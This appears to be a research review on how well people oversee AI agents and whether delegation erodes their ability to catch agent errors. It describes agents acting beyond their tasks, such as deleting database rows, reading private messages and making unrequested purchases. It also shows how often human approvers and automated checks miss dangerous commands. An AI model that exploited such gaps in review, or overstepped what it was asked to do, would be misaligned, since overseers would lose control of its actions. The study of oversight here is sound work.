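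Handling the AI's output didn't help by itself. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it. Risko's students had typed their own word lists and still missed the added word. By the same reasoning, an owner who drags each contract into the folder an agent recommends may learn little. She would probably learn more if she decided whose contract it was before looking at the recommendation.

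### Smaller studies that found no difference

Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In one, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an existing web application, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. They answered 52% of questions about the application correctly without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .59).

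With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which may have hidden some harm. The questions were mainly about code that somebody else had written, so in both conditions the students were new to most of what they had to explain, more like a temp in the consultant's office than the consultant herself.

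Among students using Copilot, those who understood more went from writing code back to looking at it about 11 times, compared with about twice for the others. Qiao and colleagues take this as a sign that active checking supports understanding. The students who understood the program may also have checked more because they knew what to check.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21 students who changed a web application of more than 200 files. A random half could use ChatGPT for the first task, and nobody could use it for the second. Oertel and colleagues summarize the result as no major difference in comprehension between the two conditions. But Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hid large differences between students. Some could plan and carry out the changes themselves. Others planned the changes but relied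 on AI to carry them out, and kept a conceptual understanding. Another group let the AI lead, finished quickly with it, and struggled without it.

The researchers derived these types from the 21 people in their study, so the types need testing on other people. If they hold up, the average effect of delegation would depend on how many people of each type a study happened to recruit, which could explain why small experiments disagree. The consultant who writes her own filing scheme and has an agent apply it would be a planner. Planners in this study understood the overall design but were weaker on execution.

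### The missing experiment with files

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people sort some of their own files, have an agent sort others, and then look for errors in both. There is also little evidence on office work more generally. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on the effects of handing mental work to AI comes mainly from learning settings.

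Researchers who test filing agents have mostly measured the agents' performance. Ou and colleagues, for example, tested agents that worked without human help. In the trial of *PaperRouter-Agent*, five research students each used the agent to file 20 papers in their own libraries. On average, its first suggestion covered 61% of the correct folders, compared with 39% for a simpler version. The researchers relied on the students to identify the correct folders, so they could not also test whether delegation had weakened the students' knowledge of their libraries.

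The email trial by Haraty and colleagues came closer, but it tested only memory for the names of groups, not whether people noticed mistakes.

Oertel and colleagues' method could be adapted for files. An owner would sort a random half of a batch of new documents, and an agent would sort the rest. A month later, researchers would put a few documents from each half in plausible but wrong folders and replace some final versions with drafts. They would then count how many of these errors the owner caught in each half. To find out whether owners missed errors because they didn't look at the files or because they didn't know them well enough, researchers could let some owners check as they normally would and tell others to examine every file.

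The result is hard to predict from the experiments with code. Sorting a contract takes less work than writing a program, so an owner may remember less from doing it and would then lose less by delegating it. But she may also have less to reason from than the programmers did, so any loss could matter more.

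## Experiments on catching an AI agent's mistakes

Oertel and colleagues asked people to search code for errors, so participants knew there were errors to find. An agent's user isn't asked to look for errors and has to decide whether to check the finished work, and how closely. In two experiments from 2026, researchers left that decision to the participants. In one, people supervised an agent whose code was sometimes wrong. In the other, they answered permission prompts, including one for a dangerous command.

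### Supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each person did six short programming tasks with an AI agent that edited the code directly. They could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. Before handing in a task, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get the code to pass. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

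The researchers controlled what the agent first wrote. In two of each person's tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the checks. Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of the 71 silent-error tasks that had results (39%).

| What the code had to do | Silent error | Fixed |
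|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in the same room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading in the log instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put people on a waiting list in order | Kept the first request it came to instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
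| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separated them again in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges and refunds | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Several of these errors could easily occur in office files. Keeping the first reading instead of the latest is much like keeping the wrong version of the consultant's report. Leaving people out of their second class resembles careless deduplication that removes a contract concerning two clients from one client's folder. Unlike the consultant, participants could look up the right answer in the task description at any time.

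The success rate varied so much between tasks that the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Spending longer on a task wasn't enough to catch a difficult error. Only one participant got the class times right, though participants spent almost nine minutes on them on average, compared with about six on the refunds.

### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required checks, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the error. In the refunds task, for example, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

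Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task. Their counts account for all 43 errors that people failed to fix:

| What people did | Errors left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognize it | 5 |
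| Recognized the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In more than half of the failures, participants made only general checks. One participant ran the tests and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. The consultant would be making a similar check if she asked her agent whether it had filed everything correctly.

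These counts also give rough estimates of *a* and *k* in the formula for missed errors. In 35 of the 71 tasks, people ran a relevant check that produced evidence of the error, so *a* was about 0.49. They recognized the error in 30 of those 35, so *k* was about 0.86. They would have caught about 31 more errors if they had produced the evidence in every task and recognized errors at the same rate, but only five more if they had recognized every error their checks revealed.

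That calculation may overstate how much more looking matters than knowing, because the two are hard to separate here. To test a charge against an equal refund, a person has to suspect that the code might mishandle refunds. The people who thought of a good test were probably also better at interpreting the result, so *k* might have been lower for everyone else.

### Skill, confidence and experience

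People who rated their Python skills higher fixed more silent errors. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents, which might have helped people guess where errors would be, made no detectable difference, so general programming skill seems to have mattered more in this experiment.

The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. After each task, people rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a silent error (79%). Average confidence in the class times task was 4.08, almost the same as the 4.13 average for all silent errors. Making an agent's work easier to follow also doesn't necessarily help people judge it better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*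 (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task they got right. They also spent longer on tasks where they recognized the error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Finding the error could partly explain both differences, since people then had to repair it and had good reason to feel they had been thorough.

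It would be hard for an employer to tell how carefully staff were checking an agent's work by counting their clicks or messages to the agent. When people fixed the error, they went without typing for 62% of the time on average, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the people who caught errors.

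### After people discover a mistake

Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (28%) up to that point, and they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) afterwards. They didn't make extra checks any more often, but they recognized more of the errors they had produced evidence of, 11 of 15 in the first half and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were good, said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

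Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no comparison group went without the results. Still, Pereira and colleagues found a similar improvement with word lists, where people who learned of one specific change to their file became better at rejecting the next one.

A visible failure seems to have had a much shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they did a task with correct code in between. If that difference is real, one task with correct code was enough to make people relax. The consultant might find a mistake in January's invoices, check February's carefully and find nothing wrong, and then barely look at March's, the month the subcontractor moves to client B.

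This evidence is weak, however, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The tasks also differed between the two groups, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

### One dangerous command among many prompts

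Anthropic tested a much simpler kind of checking, reading a permission prompt before approving it, in an experiment described in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

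Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, the one behind Claude's automatic mode. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

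| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Having them review everything the check allowed would have added very little protection, at least while they were also answering dozens of harmless prompts.

Tiredness or a habit formed during the session can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit with them, since Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, most of them probably for safe commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose. Some may not have understood what they were approving. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous but gives no examples, so it's hard to judge how many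 testers could have recognized the danger.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea of complacency, but it could have other explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that human reviewers of agents' code approved more over time and commented 28% less, and it considers earned trust and workload as well as habit. After 50 harmless prompts, it is reasonable to expect another harmless one but less reasonable to stop reading, because reading a prompt takes seconds and a destructive command could ruin weeks of work. People who had answered 50 prompts may also have been different from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, and people who click quickly probably get through more prompts.

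In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, would start in automatic mode on most plans, and it used the experiment to justify the change. The company has a commercial interest in this, since people can then leave its agent working for hours without interruption. It also chose the commands and built the check that performed so well on them. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic's article doesn't give a figure for how often its check blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

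These objections probably don't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through.

But the result doesn't apply to the consultant's silent errors. Moving a contract into the wrong client's folder destroys nothing, is easy to reverse and stays within her own files, so it isn't what a check for dangerous actions is meant to stop. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some of the agent's actions skip the check.

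### Approving everyday actions

People can do much better than 13.6% in other circumstances. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

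The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task and 94% of the necessary ones, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to about a third.

These people may have refused more than those in Anthropic's experiment because they answered only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved suspicion. Someone approving an agent's changes to their own files might also see plain descriptions, but a much smaller share of the requests would be bad.

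One action resembled the consultant's problem with her deleted notes. The assistant asked to delete an old work timesheet permanently, and 12 of the 34 agreed. Nobody had requested the deletion, which was reason enough to refuse. But the timesheet belonged to an invented scenario, so the participants couldn't know whether anyone still needed it. A real owner might know, and so might refuse when a stranger wouldn't.

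In another group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, so answering fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful. Automated checks can also miss actions that should be passed on, and Yan cites an earlier test in which they missed some when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Participants felt highly in control in every version of the experiment, whatever they had approved.

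### Sorting the misses by cause

The prompt experiment mostly suggests that people weren't looking. Recognizing a command that would be dangerous in any project doesn't require knowledge of particular files, and people don't lose that skill within one session. The decline after 50 prompts is therefore better explained by reduced attention, or by differences between the people who got that far and those who didn't.

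In the coding experiment, people clearly didn't look for the error in only six cases, where they ran just the required checks and left the error in. The 23 general checks could reflect low effort, since one participant said "these tasks felt low stakes", or not knowing what else to test. Success rose with Python skill, and in five cases people had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognize it, which suggests that a lack of knowledge explains some of the 23.

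This was general programming knowledge, though, and the beginners had never had much of it. The results show that people who know less catch fewer mistakes, but they don't show that using agents had weakened anyone's skills. The closest thing to evidence of decline comes from one of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed earlier, who said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI.

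Neither experiment reveals much about people who miss mistakes because they don't know what should be there, which is the reason that matters most for a misfiled contract. Participants had the requirements in writing in one experiment and needed no private facts in the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant study of 80 people. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 32.5% when they could also see the user's original restriction and a history of the agent's actions. Missing information seems to have caused some of the bad approvals. But people also took more than twice as long over each decision with the extra information, so they may also have checked more carefully.

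Knowledge doesn't guarantee independent judgment, either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 skilled data analysts work with an agent that favoured one of two reasonable options at each of four decisions. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured. They chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, yet afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts may have found its arguments convincing. But an owner who knows her files well might also accept an agent's choice between two plausible folders without working out which she would have picked.

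### Why neither experiment tests delegation

Everyone in the coding experiment used the agent for all six tasks, so there was no comparison group that wrote the code alone. Some participants might have made the same mistakes without the agent, because human programmers can easily merge two back-to-back classes by mistake too. The prompt experiment compared people with an automated check. It shows which caught more dangerous commands, but not whether either would have done better after handling the files.

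None of the participants worked with their own data, so the experiments also did not vary how well people knew it. The coding participants first saw each task minutes before checking it, and the testers worked in an unfamiliar environment. These experiments can't show how much the consultant's six years of knowledge would help her, or how quickly she would lose it by delegating.

Comparing the coding experiment with Oertel and colleagues' suggests that people catch more errors when they are told to look for them. Oertel and colleagues' participants found 80% of the planted errors in code they had produced with AI, about twice the share that Dissanayake's participants fixed. The comparison is rough because the errors and tasks were different. If it holds, owners could catch many more errors by setting aside time to look for them, even without knowing their files any better.

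As in the cockpit experiments, errors were much more common than they would be in a good agent's work, because four of the six coding tasks began with faulty code.

Approval prompts about files may also be hard to judge. Among 290 reports of agents misusing files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted 31 in which the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the files, and 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval. The consultant might do better with a plain list of every proposed move, but might still miss the contract's new folder in a list of 2,000 files.

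## Usage records, interviews and surveys of people who use agents

Anthropic has records of people using its agents on their own work, and researchers have interviewed, observed and surveyed users. This evidence is closer to the consultant's situation than the experiments on catching an agent's mistakes, in which people supervised work on projects that weren't their own. But nobody planted errors in the users' own work, so we rarely know how many they missed.

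### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users could approve each action or switch on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

People also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. Anthropic defined a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

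Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that they hadn't stopped paying attention.

But experienced users may also have been checking less and interrupting for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, a small increase compared with the growth in sessions where nobody approved anything.

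The growth in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Interruptions are an even poorer measure of how well people check files. A user can interrupt only while the agent is working, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. If the consultant found the misfiled contract the next morning and moved it back, she would have caught the error without interrupting the agent. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it.

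The agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. If it asked who owns the holding company, the consultant would not have to find the mistake later. But the agent will ask only if it detects some sign that its answer could be wrong, and a familiar address on the contract might make the answer look right.

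### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The difference suggests that they aren't careless about everything the agent shows them.

Neither figure measures how well people catch errors. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless. Someone who rejects a plan may have found a mistake or thought of something to add.

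A plan is probably easier to judge because it describes the work as a whole, and the user knows what they wanted. The consultant could catch a bad filing scheme, such as sorting her client work by file type, but not a mistake in applying a good one. A plan to make one folder for each client would look right to her, but it wouldn't show where the agent was going to put the holding company's contract.

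Many people also see few permission prompts. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the damage. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved each action by hand and 2.4% of those that used Anthropic's automated check. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and the users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The scale was also meant for damage to a whole company, so a mistake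 such as putting a contract in the wrong folder would score low.

### What knowledge of the task adds

People who know more about a task should be better at directing an agent and judging its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for this effect in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale.

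This expertise is separate from programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules an account reconciliation script must follow, and who notices the unusual month-end case it gets wrong. The consultant needs much the same knowledge to check her ledger.

A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved similar kinds of work of similar value.

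| Result | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit came between the novice and intermediate levels. If the same is true of checking files, the consultant could forget a good deal about her clients before her checking became much worse. The danger would be greater for an assistant who had never learned about them. But Anthropic compared different people and did not follow anyone who was losing knowledge.

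The comparison is also partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts, so the study can't establish that expertise helped them catch mistakes.

The measure of success has a similar weakness, because a silent error can pass as a success. Suppose the agent charges the subcontractor to the wrong client in March's ledger, and the consultant looks at the ledger and tells the agent that everything is correct. Her confirmation would count as evidence that the session had succeeded.

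The study is more useful for showing what people hand over. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For the consultant's files, choosing to sort by client would be a decision about what to do. Deciding which client a contract belongs to, where her errors are, would probably be a decision about how to do it. Experts also delegated more at a time, with a typical instruction leading to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. The people best able to judge the work may therefore have more of it to check after each instruction.

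### How developers check an agent's work

Usage records can't show what people understood about the work they approved. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 software developers about this in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly in their jobs. The researchers found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
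- planning the job with the agent, often by dividing it into small pieces
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched the agent work. When they stepped in, it was often because a run had taken unusually long. This makes it less likely that experienced users' interruptions come from close attention, although these developers mostly gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly.

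Several people said they knew less about code that an agent had written. One said, "my understanding of it is very surface level", and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another compared reading the code to reading somebody else's handwriting. These remarks fit the finding by Oertel and colleagues that people took longer to find errors in code they had produced with AI.

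One developer avoided the problem by reading and approving every line, because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know how the code worked. The consultant may have a similar reason to stay informed if clients often call with questions about their contracts. But developers who only wanted a quick prototype saw little reason to review the code carefully.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing. Each has a likely equivalent for the consultant:

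| Developers' shortcut | What the consultant might do | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent followed its plan | Approve one folder per client and look no further | The contract under the wrong client |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Check that the ledger total matches the payments | The invoice charged to the wrong client |
| Skim the output or the agent's summary | Glance through the new folders | The changed fee |
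| Trust the agent on unfamiliar material | Accept its decisions about a project she has forgotten | The deleted notes |

The last shortcut illustrates how knowing less can lead people to check less. One developer usually trusted the AI when it used a software library the developer didn't know. Another reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had learned within the past month. This developer thought the lines "looked legit", but admitted not knowing the language well enough to judge.

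The interviews are good evidence of how these developers worked and what they found hard, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone's reviews caught errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents.

Less experienced people have more basic difficulties. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people think aloud as they tried simple tasks with two commercial agents. Most succeeded, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected, and the agents produced more messages than people could comfortably follow. These are gaps in people's knowledge of the agent, not of their own data.

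### Checking how the agent got its answer

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used the data from one fly to represent all of them.

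That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

The consultant's invoices have the same problem. If the agent charges the subcontractor's time to client A because her earlier invoices all went there, it gets January and February right. Someone checking those entries would find nothing wrong and might reasonably trust the agent with March. To foresee the mistake in March, the consultant would have to ask how the agent chooses the client.

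The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had a quick way to check a different analysis, which labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that didn't happen, he knew something had already gone wrong.

Ryo could do this at a glance because he knew how flies walk, but the plot would not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the program will still run and the plot will still look plausible. Similarly, the consultant might notice at once if a subcontractor's monthly total had doubled, but a normal total charged to the wrong client would look fine.

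Reading everything the agent did would be a more thorough check, but it is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe an earlier study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The laboratory case shows what careful checking can require, but not how often people do it, because the team was there to find agents' mistakes and had decided in advance what a correct method looked like. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two projects are not fully independent evidence about oversight.

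### People who let an agent organize their files

Few first-hand accounts describe what people knew about their files after an agent had organized them. In *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files*, the agent also renamed 67 files with names such as "Untitled (35)". The blogger judged its suggestions about 70% accurate. If that estimate applied to all 67 files, around 20 of the new names would have been wrong or misleading. Judging a name is easier than judging where a contract belongs, because the owner can open the file and compare its name with its contents.

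The blogger wrote the post while the agent sorted tax receipts into folders. This was a sensible use of the time, but it divided the blogger's attention between the post and the receipts.

*28 Gigabytes of Chaos* is by someone who had sometimes repeated old work after failing to find it. The writer watched an agent rearrange years of material, then looked through the new folders and found forgotten work and a presentation that had been missing the week before. Delegation seems to have improved this person's knowledge of the files, at least at first. The agent then filed another 677 documents in five minutes, and the writer doesn't mention checking any of them.

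Other people used AI but made the filing decisions themselves. One reader of the blog post about 2,200 files found that the agent couldn't undo its changes, so preferred to ask for a suggested folder structure and then move and delete everything by hand. In *Claude Cowork File Manager App*, Toback (2026) describes asking Cowork to build a tool for quickly reviewing each file and choosing where to put it. If making decisions about files helps people remember them, he would keep most of that benefit and still save some work.

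None of these people reports losing track of their files, but they wrote soon after the tidying, probably too early for such a problem to show.

Owners also might not notice if they later lost the ability to find their own files. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them* suggests asking the agent where a file went. As long as the consultant can do that, she has little reason to check whether she could have found the file herself.

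### Surveys of people's confidence in checking

Surveys can reach more people than interviews, but they usually depend on what people believe about their own checking. Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. This is consistent with both complacency and a loss of skill. But each person was surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether trusting the AI made people think less critically or whether people who already thought less critically were quicker to trust it.

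A survey repeated over time could help to separate these possibilities. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. They asked whether people could check answers, including those from AI, to problems of varying difficulty.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
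|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Could check simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Could check difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Could check complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The surveys are weak evidence that people lost confidence in their ability to check as they used AI more. For difficult and complex problems, confidence rose between the first two surveys, when daily use was also rising. The surveys also covered only 21, 36 and 23 people. The fall in confidence from 85.7% to 68.1% is roughly the difference between 18 people out of 21 and 15 out of 22, which could easily be due to chance.

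The participants also changed between surveys. Some left and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. By the third survey, participants rated some of the same mathematical problems as harder than the first group had. They might have lost skill, or the later group might have been weaker at mathematics from the start. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group that avoided AI, and acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about cause.

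They also never gave participants a faulty AI answer to see whether they could find the error. Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. On the hardest problem in the third survey, 93.8% of those who rated their solution thought it was correct, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were. The two percentages may not cover the same people, because the researchers asked only ChatGPT users for these ratings. Still, with a gap that large, losing some confidence might have made people more realistic about their checking without making them worse at it.

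## Case reports from an accounting firm and from damaged files

Six months may be too short for people to lose a skill. Staff at an accounting firm in Northern Europe relied on one program for seven years before managers withdrew it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed the accountants, who were struggling to do the work by hand again, for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

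The program was specialized accounting software, not an AI agent, but it did most of an office routine by itself while the accountants stayed responsible for the result. The consultant's monthly ledger works the same way.

### What the accountants could no longer do

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies. Part of this work was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and other long-lasting property lose value. In the firm's country, the loss of value in a company's accounts can differ from the loss in its tax return, and accountants must track the difference. If they leave it unadjusted for several years, it becomes hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so people learn the job mostly by doing it.

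The firm introduced the program in 2008. Accountants entered the price of each item and a method for calculating its loss of value. The program calculated the loss and produced reports that looked just like the official tax form. In 2015 managers replaced it with a central system that had no special functions for fixed assets, and the accountants had to go back to Excel.

Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients started asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, a task the old program had always done automatically. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy said "we kind of didn't even know" that the program did this or that it had to be done.

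More careful checking would hardly have helped Amy, because a person who doesn't know that a step exists can't notice that it is missing. In the formula for missed errors, her *k* for this error was close to zero.

Amy had not exactly lost this knowledge, though, because she and a colleague, Mary, had joined the department at about the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points of the work. They resemble the assistant who has only ever reviewed the agent's entries in the consultant's ledger. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and much more experience with fixed assets, is closer to the consultant, and she too said she felt unsure how to do the task once the program was gone. So the firm's problem seems to have been partly that experienced people forgot how to do the work and partly that newer people never learned.

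### Why nobody noticed for seven years

After 2008, the program largely eliminated the errors and unclear items that had been common in the firm's tax reports. The tax agency had fewer questions, so the accountants spent less time explaining their figures.

The accountants were still supposed to check the program's reports, but they began submitting them without doing so. When the agency asked about something, Mary pasted in the program's suggested answer. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that accountants in that country can face penalties for wrong tax reports, including prison in extreme cases. Their behaviour suggests that responsibility alone may not be enough to keep people checking, even when they have more reason to be careful than students copying word lists.

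It is less clear that the accountants were complacent, because the program made hardly any errors and each skipped check probably did the firm no harm at the time. But checking reports also gave them practice in working out how the figures fit together, and they lost that practice when they skipped the checks. The consultant could lose it too if her agent became so accurate that reading the ledger seemed pointless.

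The firm had taken some precautions. The program could show how it had processed each asset, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm also appointed one accountant as a specialist to attend outside training and teach the others. Amy often stopped listening in these sessions because the program already handled everything they covered. Managers didn't test what anyone had learned. The specialist was unhappy about losing the program and left soon after the decision, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge with them.

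Even the head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised by how little her staff understood. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the employee said they came from the program's report.

### How the accountants recovered

Consultants from the program's maker traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

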